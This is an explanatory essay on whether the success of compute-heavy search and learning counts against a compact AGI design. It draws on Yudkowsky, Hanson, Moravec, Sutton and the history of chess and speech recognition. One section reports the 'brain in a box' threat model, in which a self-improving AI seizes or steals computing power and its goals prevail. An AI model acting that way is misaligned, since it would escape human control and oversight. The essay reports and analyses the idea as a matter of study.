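# Does the success of compute-heavy general methods count against a compact AGI design?

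## What was the compact AGI design that people expected?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. For decades, some researchers expected it to come from a few deep ideas, which a small team would write into a modest program, perhaps running on an ordinary computer. AI's largest gains instead came from general techniques running on ever more computing power, a pattern that the computer scientist Rich Sutton named "the bitter lesson" in 2019. How far this record counts against the older expectation depends on exactly what people expected, which varied.

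Search means that a program tries many possible moves, plans or designs and keeps the best it finds. Learning means that a program improves from examples or from trial and error, so nobody has to write the skill in by hand. Both are general methods, meaning that they work in many domains and get better with more computation. The learning systems behind most recent AI are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly computes an output, measures its error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Running the network afterwards doesn't change the weights, so a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. Researchers count this arithmetic, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions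 or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Older writers often give a machine's speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

### Five ways for a design to be small

"Compact" is a looser word than any of these, because it can refer to several properties that don't necessarily go together. A design can require people to write only a short program. It can rest on few insights, so that only a handful of discoveries are still needed to build a working system. It can also need little hardware, few people to build it, or little data, meaning the examples, facts and experience it must absorb before it works well.

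AIXI, a formal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, can be written as a single equation. It receives observations and rewards, and it chooses actions. At every step, it treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long gets the weight (1/2)^n, so shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, count more. AIXI then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring under each hypothesis, averages the results by weight, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

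AIXI is about as compact as a design can get in code and insights, but no computer can run it. It would have to determine what every possible program eventually outputs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, even whether it ever stops. Hutter's cut-down version considers only programs up to n bits long and runs each for t steps, so each action takes around t × 2^n steps. At 300 bits, which is fewer than forty typed characters, 2^n already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

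### A clever design, and a complicated one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wanted nearly the reverse. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he argued that intelligence has no single essence and that the search for one was central to AI's earlier failures. He called this search "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding one simple layer beneath many phenomena, and he thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years trying to do the same. One project treated deduction as the key to the mind, another chose parallel processing, and each discarded its predecessors' work along with their theory. His example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. It had produced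 unprecedented results, but almost nobody reused its methods.

Yudkowsky proposed a "supersystem" rather than a single key to intelligence. Its parts depend on one another as organs do, so losing one can disable the whole. He arranged them on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation (the inner train of mental sentences). To show how much the mind does unconsciously, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges in less than a second. His mind had to pick out shape from "triangular", find that a flat triangle does not fit a solid bulb, substitute a solid form, and then round off the edges because sharp glass cuts. A program that stores "light bulb" as a bare label, linked to other bare labels, can do none of this.

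AI researchers call such webs of labels semantic nets, and Yudkowsky thought them poisonous to the field. He compared building them to trying to automate arithmetic without knowing how a chip adds. Covering every sum of two 32-bit numbers would mean writing down 2^64 separate facts, about 18 billion billion, while an adding circuit needs a few hundred logic gates. His design therefore did not depend on people typing in what they know, so evidence against hand-engineered knowledge, the facts and rules that people write into a system, does not by itself count against it.

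He was almost as critical of neural networks. He grouped them with search trees and evolutionary algorithms as standalone tools that could be trained on many problems but were no substitute for a complete mind. The later record bears much more directly on this view.

By the five measures, this was an odd sort of compactness. Yudkowsky said that even a primitive version might need a tremendous amount of functional complexity, so the code would not be short. He did not promise small hardware either, and wrote that a human brain far outpowers any supercomputer of 2002 if each signal across a synapse counts as one FLOP. The project was still within reach of a programming team because the team would write a seed AI rather than the finished mind. A seed AI is designed to understand and modify itself, and so to improve its own ability to make improvements. Human culture had grown quickly while the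 brains producing it stayed the same, but a seed AI would also improve the mind doing the improving.

Yudkowsky warned against treating self-improvement as a shortcut. He expected a young seed AI to be bad at programming, as at everything else, so its human programmers would do nearly all the work for a long time. Self-improvement could help only once they had built something with real, if weak, general intelligence.

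### Ten insights and a desktop computer

The numbers that people remember came later, in Yudkowsky's debates with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They debated on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

In the live debate, Yudkowsky guessed that AGI needed "about ten more insights". He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. He counted an advance the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality as one insight, and made his estimate by looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much the field already understood. He admitted that this was an intuition and hard to quantify.

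He had a firmer argument for a small design. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of it to be junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the design of the whole body, including the brain, and he judged the brain's design to be less complicated than Windows Vista. He also observed that the cortex has only 52 major areas on each side, but his 2002 paper opens with the same 52 areas as a sign of how complex intelligence is. The two uses are compatible, since a machine with dozens of specialised parts is much more complex than an equation of physics but simpler than a commercial operating system. He consistently thought that intelligence involved too many principles for one formula, but few enough for one team to handle.

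The genome argument limits how long the recipe for intelligence has to be, but not how much search it takes to find it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) himself cited an estimate that evolution went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. The argument also leaves out the years of experience a newborn needs to become a competent adult.

Yudkowsky's guess about hardware was more casual. In a December 2008 comment on one of Hanson's posts, he suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even on one from 1996. He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain especially well, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, which must force the brain to compute wastefully. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

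### Content and raw power

Hanson thought that anyone counting insights this way was wrong about where ability comes from. He distinguished a mind's architecture, or general design, from its content, the knowledge, routines and skills it has accumulated, and he attributed nearly all of its ability to content. He said that New York has roads and subways in the wrong places, yet few New Yorkers would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because a city's value lies in the many people there doing many specific things.

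Hanson's historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. Engelbart understood the key ideas of personal computing years before others did, and he led a skilled team that used its tools to build better tools. If a few insights were enough, that team should have advanced much faster than everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

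Yudkowsky answered by pointing to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA and have almost the same brain areas. The two lines split only five million years ago, which left little time for new brain machinery to evolve. Yet chimpanzees do no science, however much chimpanzee knowledge they acquire. He argued that a small difference in architecture had opened a gap that content could not close. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the human advantage was culture, because language let people pass on insights and accumulate them. He argued that culture yields little until it crosses a threshold, so the gap doesn't require a great difference in brain design. Humans became dominant only once, and that case fits both explanations.

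According to the same summary, the disagreement comes down to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights are. Large insights could put one team far ahead, whereas small ones would spread among many teams. Hanson expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of content and computing power, and he noted that most AI successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

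The roboticist Hans Moravec had put hardware first since the 1970s. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, a mainframe that AI researchers used. He estimated that the eye and brain handle ten images a second and pass each through about a thousand layers of processing, or 10,000 simple operations per second on million-pixel images. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec blamed that gap for much of the field's disappointing progress. He compared AI to early aviation, where designers had struggled because their engines were too weak. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and that engineers could refine the wings after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

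Moravec also complained about colleagues who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, a quarter of a century before Yudkowsky named the complaint. In response, Yudkowsky wanted a more careful design, whereas Moravec wanted bigger computers and more experiments.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed at once in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an early and blunt statement of the small-hardware view. He believed that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. He proposed testing Moravec's claim by reasoning that if computers lacked only speed, a slow one would still succeed if left to run long enough. On Moravec's figures, fully analyzing one picture should take 160,000 seconds, or about two days,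 and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The objection is strong, but it overlooks how much researchers learn from being able to run a program a thousand times instead of once. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in power.

McCarthy did not change his mind about what was necessary. He later wrote in *Basic Questions*, a set of answers for the general public, that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy joking that the missing breakthroughs amounted to two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's estimate of the brain's power rose from one trillion operations per second to 100 trillion, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. Expensive workstations of the mid-1990s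 managed about 100 million instructions per second (MIPS), so Yudkowsky's 1996 desktop had roughly a millionth of the power Moravec thought was required.

Even Moravec did not think that faster hardware would be enough. Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, asked him why, if computing power sets the pace, we shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that if the cost of computing power halved every year, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have machines fast enough for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14. But he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in that time, since much of progress depends on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". He also said that human intuition rests on terabytes of accumulated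 knowledge. On his account, AGI would eventually run on a cheap machine, but developing it would take many people and a great deal of data.

### Why the size of the design mattered for risk

These differences mattered most to people who feared what an AGI might do. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe how he pictured it arriving. In this scenario, a small team adds a few deep insights to what others have published and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Outsiders would see none of this work. When someone in the 2011 audience asked whether such a team would release nothing until the end, Yudkowsky joked that the basement would have no windows. He worried little about governments because he thought AI would be solved by well-chosen researchers with the freedom to think, not by large numbers of staff or computers.

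Small hardware needs would also make the change sudden. If human-level thought fits on a desktop, the world already has far more computing power than the first AGI would need, and the AGI could rent or steal the surplus. Yudkowsky contrasted the brain in the human line, which grew fivefold over some five million years, with an AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

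Yudkowsky described how an AI's improvements might compound by borrowing k from nuclear physics, where it means the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI would resemble the fast case if each improvement led to more than one further improvement and none had to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expected this, but he had no measurement of k for AI and presented the matter as an open problem. By 2013 his scenario also allowed for projects outside a basement, such as one at Google, a hedge fund or a government. The trigger might be someone with money who applied unprecedented computing power to algorithms that scale tolerably well.

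A sudden, local change would leave little room to correct mistakes. A project one week ahead of its nearest rival could gain a permanent lead, and its AI's goals would then prevail. Yudkowsky concluded that people would probably get one chance to build a smarter-than-human AI that cared about the same things they did. Caution would make the race harder to win, because a team that required its AI to prove that each change it made to itself was correct would move more slowly than careless competitors.

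If Hanson was right, many AIs would improve together and trade what they learned, laggards would catch up, and people would have some time to react. He thought there was only a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, but in 2011 he told the audience that the chance existed and that somebody ought to be working on it.

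## What does the bitter lesson claim, and how could it count against a compact AGI?

Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, from March 2019, is the best-known statement of Moravec's view that AI needed more power before it needed more cleverness. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

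### Why built-in knowledge helps first and hinders later

Sutton started from the price of computation, which had fallen exponentially for decades. He thought most researchers worked as if their computing power would never change. If it didn't, building in human knowledge of the problem would be almost the only way to get better results. But as the price falls, researchers can soon use much more computation. If the price halves every two years, for instance, the same budget buys nearly three times as much after a three-year project, and about a thousand times as much after twenty years.

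He then went through chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and made four observations. Researchers often tried to build their knowledge into their programs. This always helped in the short term, and it pleased the researchers. In the long run the gains levelled off, and the built-in knowledge even hindered further progress. The breakthrough eventually came from scaling up search and learning instead. The lesson is bitter because the winning methods made so little use of the ideas researchers had favoured.

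According to *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), methods that work on explicit facts and rules became central to early AI because limited computation forced people to simplify. For example, a chess expert's rule that a rook is worth five pawns spares a slow computer from playing out every exchange to the end.

Cheap computation alone doesn't explain why expert rules later hold a program back. Suppose the rules let a program play as well as a rival that has ten times the computing power. If they give the same tenfold advantage on every computer, the program stays ahead as both get faster. It loses its lead only if the rules stop it from making good use of extra power, or if the people who wrote them never try to use that power.

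Sutton suggested that hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less suited to general methods. He also suggested that time spent on knowledge is time not spent on scaling, and that researchers become psychologically committed to one approach. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that starting with human knowledge and scaling up afterwards isn't bad in principle. He said it had always turned out badly in practice, but admitted that he was speculating about why. The lesson is therefore a historical pattern with a plausible explanation, and it doesn't prove that starting with human knowledge must fail.

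Sutton drew two conclusions. The first is that search and learning are powerful because they seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He thought they should build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that let a machine work out that complexity for itself. He wanted AI that can make discoveries as people do, without having people's existing discoveries built in.

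### What the lesson leaves alone

In Hanson's terms, Sutton advised people to design the architecture and let the machine acquire the content. He agreed with Hanson that the content is vast, but a method for acquiring it can be short. AIXI is the extreme case, since its single equation contains no facts about the world.

Sutton later told Patel that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", because they relied only on general principles, and reserved "strong" for systems full of human knowledge. He said the weak methods had "just totally won", and that this gratified him because he had always rooted for simple basic principles.

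In 2023 Richard Sutton partnered with John Carmack, who expects AGI to be a short program. Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, had founded a small AGI company, Keen Technologies, with $20 million from investors. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he predicted that the code for AGI would come to a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million. He based this on a version of Yudkowsky's genome argument, putting the brain's share of human DNA at about 40 megabytes. He separately guessed that the field was about half a dozen insights away from AGI. But he also described intelligence as "a simple program exploited at massive scale". In Amii's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), Sutton said that the two had "a common view of what is needed", so evidently neither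 saw a conflict between short code and heavy computation.

However, a simple way of learning does not guarantee a simple machine. Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) compared modern AI with associationism, the old theory that minds learn gradually by linking one experience to another. He found that one kind of error-driven learning underlies systems as different as language models and game players, much as associationists had hoped. Yet these systems also depend on architectures that people had to invent and that go far beyond anything the associationists imagined.

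### The missing premises

Sutton's essay draws no conclusion about the size of an AGI. Anyone who wants to use it against a compact design has to add something like the following:

1. What happened in chess, Go, speech and vision will also happen with general intelligence.
2. Insight into how minds learn and reason is the same sort of thing as knowledge of chess or phonetics, so it will also lose to computation.
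3. The winning method will need enormous computing power even after people understand it well, and not only when someone first gets it to work.
4. A system that needs so much computing power is not compact, even if its program is short.

The weakest of these premises is that insight into learning resembles knowledge of chess. Sutton treats them as opposites. He recommends looking for better ways to learn from experience, and such discoveries become more valuable as computers get faster. Without this premise, the lesson is little evidence against a design with short code or few insights. It can still count against one that needs little hardware, but that depends almost entirely on whether the winning method continues to need a lot of computation, which an essay about past winners cannot settle. Hardware matters a great deal to the basement scenario, because an AGI that needs a huge data centre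 cannot grow unseen on a desktop.

A sceptic can strengthen the weak premise by making it about researchers instead of methods. Experts in several fields overestimated how far their own understanding would take them and underestimated what more computing power would do. Someone who looks through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and decides that AGI is ten insights away may be making the same mistake about intelligence itself. This is a fair reason to distrust Yudkowsky's guess about a desktop computer, but a weaker reason to distrust Carmack, who assumed large scale from the start and expected suitable hardware to become reasonably common within a decade.

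### Three hypotheses about what AGI will require

There are at least three different expectations about AGI here, and two of them involve a short program, so asking only whether AGI will be compact is too coarse for this evidence. Yudkowsky's and McCarthy's remarks about hardware fit the first expectation, that a few insights would let AGI run on a modest machine. Sutton's position is closer to the second, a simple learner that needs vast computation, and Carmack's falls somewhere between the two. Hanson held the third, expecting many accumulated parts.

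Some recent defenders of the many-parts view accept the bitter lesson. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish knowledge of a domain from specialization in it. They argue that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. One reason is that a network trained on unrelated tasks can get worse at each, since the tasks compete for the same weights. They call the brain "a system of systems" and doubt that any single architecture will be enough.

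The table gives rough predictions for each hypothesis. The entries are simplifications, and Yudkowsky in particular expected a more complicated program than "short" suggests.

| Hypothesis | Code | Hardware | Data | Innovations still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few insights on modest hardware | Short, or at least within reach of one team | A desktop computer or a few servers | Modest, perhaps comparable to one person's experience | About ten |
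| A simple learner needing vast compute | Short, perhaps tens of thousands of lines | Large data centres, at least for training | Vast, whether people supply it or the system gathers it | Few |
| Many accumulated parts | Long, and growing with each new ability | Large in total, spread over many systems | Vast, and different for each part | Hundreds or thousands, mostly small |

Sutton's history counts against trying to write the contents of a mind by hand. It is much less helpful for choosing between the first two rows, because learning should beat hand-written rules under both, and they differ in how much computation the learning takes. The third row is also compatible with this history, provided that the parts learn their content.

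### Four defeats or one?

Sutton's four examples feel stronger together than any one would alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, shows how much stronger they should feel. The rule is simplest to use with odds, where 1 to 1 means that two hypotheses are equally likely. Updating the odds means multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

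All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Take the odds that AGI needs only modest hardware, as against vast computation, and start them at 1 to 1. Suppose that a victory for heavy computation in a field such as chess has a 40% chance if modest hardware is enough for AGI, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, so one such victory halves the odds. If four victories are independent, the calculation is

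1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

and the probability that modest hardware is enough falls from 50% to about 6%.

Sutton gives a reason to doubt that the four victories are independent, as he names the falling price of computation as the "ultimate reason" for the whole pattern. If cheap computation was bound to win in all four fields once it had won in one, the later victories provide no further evidence. The odds that modest hardware is enough then stay at 1/2, a probability of 33%. It is more realistic to assume that the later victories were likely but not certain. Suppose that, after the first, each of the other three had a 90% chance if modest hardware is enough and a 95% chance if it isn't. The odds are then 1/2 × (0.90/0.95)³, or about 0.43, a probability of 30%.

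The right figure is probably closer to 1/2 than to 1/16. Deep neural networks won in both speech and vision, so even the winning technique was partly the same. Still, the fields had different experts and problems, and cheap computation could have failed in one of them, so the later cases add some evidence.

If growth in computation is the common cause behind the pattern, the pattern may also weaken when that growth slows. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next seventy years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the growth may not last because larger computing projects take longer to complete. Laboratories can keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the compute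 they own, but after that the growth must slow. Slower growth would weaken the pressure that has favoured compute-heavy methods, though it would not create a route to AGI that needs little compute.

### Is it a general law?

Some critics accept Sutton's history but deny that it generalizes. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that success is easy to define and measure in all four of his fields. A chess game has a winner, a transcript either matches the speech or doesn't, and people can label most pictures. A company that wants to automate its own messy work often cannot define a good result, and a learning system has little to learn from until someone does. An AGI would have to do a lot of this kind of work, which weakens the inference from Sutton's four fields to AGI.

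The same essay offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its developers put a small neural network, hundreds of times smaller than the largest one used by its rival Leela, inside a carefully engineered search, and Stockfish beat Leela. This shows that more computation is not the only way to win. But Stockfish still learned how to judge positions and searches enormous numbers of them, so its success is little evidence for the value of hand-written chess knowledge.

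According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), both sides of the argument have mostly relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations rather than systematic tests. Sutton argued from history, while Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who argued that reliable generalization needs built-in structure, listed candidate structures but did not systematically test whether current systems have them.

Another complaint is that "human knowledge" is too vague for the lesson to be testable. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a soft reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a hard reading, that scale is all you need. The hard reading became popular, but Sutton's essay doesn't support it, since he called for better methods of discovery as well as bigger computers. Walton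 (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, accepts that scale is necessary but denies that it alone can explain recent progress, because newer small models often outperform older large ones.

Even the soft version doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Sutton meant AI researchers' knowledge of a domain. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text, take in the knowledge of everyone who wrote the text, and Sutton is unsure whether they are an example of his lesson. Rogers thinks the comparison with games misled people, because a program can generate unlimited games by playing against itself but can't generate true facts about the world. People therefore have to keep supplying those facts.

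Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that a system which learns everything from scratch throws away what evolution and culture have already worked out, and must use computation to rediscover it. If so, there is a trade-off between two kinds of compactness, because a design that inherits less knowledge will probably need more hardware.

In *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the winning systems still relied on human design. His main example was the convolutional network, the kind of neural network behind the successes in image labelling. It applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People designed it that way because they knew objects can appear anywhere. Brooks estimated that making a network learn this for itself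 would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks said that other human work had moved from building in knowledge to preparing training data. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. Engineers could build in this ability, called colour constancy, or assemble and label enough pictures for a network to learn it. Brooks counted both as putting knowledge in, and called it "sleight of hand" to count only one. He also wanted to include the cost of electricity and hardware. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

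He made a similar argument about robots in 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he credited the breakthroughs in speech, images and language partly to front ends that engineers designed for each domain to put the data into a form a network could use.

Sutton had already conceded some of this when he noted in his essay that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". That is hard to reconcile with his advice a few lines later not to build in symmetries, since convolution builds in the symmetry that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture.

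When a molecule turns in space, the forces on its atoms turn with it. Designers of neural networks that model atoms can build this rule in or leave the network to learn it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that networks with the rule built in improved faster as compute grew. In such studies, error typically falls in proportion to compute raised to some negative power. To illustrate, a thousand times more compute would halve the error if the exponent were −0.1 and cut it to a quarter if the exponent were −0.2. The benefit of the built-in rule therefore grew with scale, whereas Sutton would have expected it to shrink.

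The difference probably comes from the kind of knowledge involved. The rule about rotation is exactly true and leaves the network free to learn everything else, whereas a chess proverb is only roughly true and can steer a program away from good moves. Programmers also often combine general and special methods. *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong*, a forum post, gives the example of quicksort, a general sorting algorithm that programmers usually pair with a simpler one for very short lists. The lesson therefore applies more to approximate, hand-written content than to a few exact constraints.

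The number of such constraints matters for a compact AGI. Convolution takes few lines of code and works on almost any image, so a design that needed only a dozen ideas like it would still be small. But Brooks also thought that most machine-learning problems needed a network and training procedure that people had designed for that problem. If general intelligence turns out to be like that, the number of ideas needed will grow with the number of tasks, and Hanson's account of many parts will describe it better than either kind of short program.

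## Did search and learning really beat human knowledge in chess, speech, vision and common sense?

Sutton is broadly right about which programs won in his four fields. But the losing programs varied widely, and people designed more of the winning ones by hand than his essay suggests.

### Chess

Nearly every chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions by how promising they look. The computation required grows quickly with each extra move it looks ahead. If players always had ten moves to choose from, there would be 10,000 sequences of four moves and a million of six. Alan Turing's early chess algorithm looked only two moves ahead. No computer of the time could run it, and working out a single move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022).

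Some researchers hoped to avoid this explosion by copying strong players, who seriously consider only a few moves. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, spent years on a program meant to choose moves as a master does, but it never became a serious competitor. David Wilkins's PARADISE, from around 1980, used about 200 hand-written rules to recognize threats and form plans. It solved hard tactical problems while examining very few positions, but Wilkins built it only for sharp positions in the middle of a game. In 1973, a team at Northwestern University stopped trying to pick out promising moves and switched to a new program that examined every legal move to a fixed depth. It won most of the decade's American computer chess championships.

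IBM's Deep Blue took the Northwestern approach much further. It was a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and it searched about 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives a figure of two positions a second for its opponent, the world champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won their first match 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

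Besides speed, Deep Blue's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited search extensions, which follow forcing lines deeper than quiet ones, a database of grandmaster games, and a complex evaluation function that recognized roughly 8,000 patterns. They had tried to include every consideration they found in chess books, then added more to cover the known weaknesses of computer play. Grandmasters helped them tune the function. Deep Blue therefore contained far more hand-written chess knowledge than PARADISE did, and it learned very little. Its victory shows that chess knowledge worked better when combined with a huge search than when used in place of one.

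Learning took over much later, and the free program Stockfish is the clearest example because its developers tested both approaches in the same engine. Until 2020 Stockfish evaluated positions with formulas that experts had written and developers had tuned. Its search skips any line of play once it has proved that one of the players would avoid it. In August 2020 the developers kept that search and added a small neural network that could evaluate positions instead. An ordinary processor can run the network quickly because a typical move changes only one or two pieces, and the program recalculates only the part of the network that those pieces affect.

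A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent scores about 64% on average, counting a draw as half a win. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, which made it about 93 points stronger. It searched only half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The developers deleted the old formulas in August 2023. By then the formulas were about 250 points weaker than the network, *SF wiki exploration* reports, so an engine that still used them would have scored about 19% against one that used the network.

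This is strong evidence against hand-written evaluation, because the opponents differed in little else. But people still design other parts of the engine. The search is the product of decades of engineering, and people choose the network's inputs. The notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, describe new inputs that encode which pieces are under threat, and the notes for Stockfish 19 describe inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release was about 45 Elo points stronger than the one before, though other improvements also contributed.

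The finished network is small partly because other programs did an enormous amount of computation to produce its training data. Its first versions learned from scores that Stockfish's own search had produced, so in effect they learned from the hand-written formulas. Recent versions learn from hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela's much larger network, which learned by playing against itself.

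The hardware needed to beat a world champion also shrank quickly. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) predicted that a single newer chip could search 30 million positions a second, perhaps enough to win from a desktop or even a laptop. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a PC that searched only about 8 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a later study that found a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC with a 100 MHz processor.

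So the first machine to win needed a supercomputer, and later ones did not. This gives some support to the view that AGI will eventually fit on modest hardware, but less to the view that the first AGI will, because nobody in 1994 knew how to write the modern program, and its developers found many of its refinements by running huge numbers of test games on much faster computers.

### Speech

In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University produced two very different systems. One, Hearsay-II, had separate modules for elements such as syllables, words and phrases, each containing its own expert knowledge. The modules wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could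 build on or revise them.

Harpy was simpler. Its builders merged the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into one network of about 15,000 states. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. Harpy used a method called beam search, which moved through the incoming sound one step at a time, compared each step with the states it could have reached, and kept only the paths that scored close to the best.

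In the final tests in 1976, Harpy understood about 95% of sentences and was the only system to meet the targets. Hearsay-II came fairly close. A system from the engineering firm BBN understood 44%, but its task was harder because its grammar allowed about six times as many possible words at each point.

Harpy is a poor fit for Sutton's description of this contest as a win for statistical methods that did much more computation. Its general structure came from Dragon, an earlier statistical system, but people wrote its grammar and pronunciation dictionary. It learned only what the basic sounds were like, with a little adjustment for each speaker. It also used less computation than Hearsay-II, running about 28 million instructions per second of speech. The 1976 result is one of the better historical cases for a compact design, because a simple search through human-supplied knowledge beat a more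 complicated way of organizing such knowledge.

Statistics won more clearly in the 1980s, with hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as the output of a process that passes through a series of hidden states, which correspond roughly to parts of speech sounds. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of sound and a probability of leading to each other state. Training adjusts these probabilities until the model makes a collection of recorded speech as likely as possible. To recognize a recording, the system looks for the sequence of words W that maximizes

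P(sound | W) × P(W)

The hidden Markov model gives the first factor, the probability of hearing that sound if someone says those words. The system estimates the second, the probability that someone would say those words, by counting how often words follow one another in text.

A recording with T time steps and a model with N states allows N^T possible paths. With 100 of each, that is 10^200 paths, too many for any computer to check. But the best path to any state must extend the best path to some state one time step earlier, so the program only has to store one path for each state. This takes about N² × T operations, or a million in this example. The method fits in a few lines of code, and no amount of hardware could have replaced it.

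The statistical systems still benefited from knowledge of speech. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, also from Carnegie Mellon, recognized continuous speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. On a 997-word task it got 96% of words right with a restrictive grammar and 71% without one. Lee and his colleagues achieved this partly by building their knowledge of speech into the learned models. For example, they gave short words such as "the" and "of" their own models, because people tend to slur them.

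Deep learning took over speech recognition around 2011. At first, researchers kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the part that scored how well each sound matched each state. With the same 309 hours of training speech, this cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. A compact design would need this kind of improvement in learning from less data, but the new method achieved it by using more computation.

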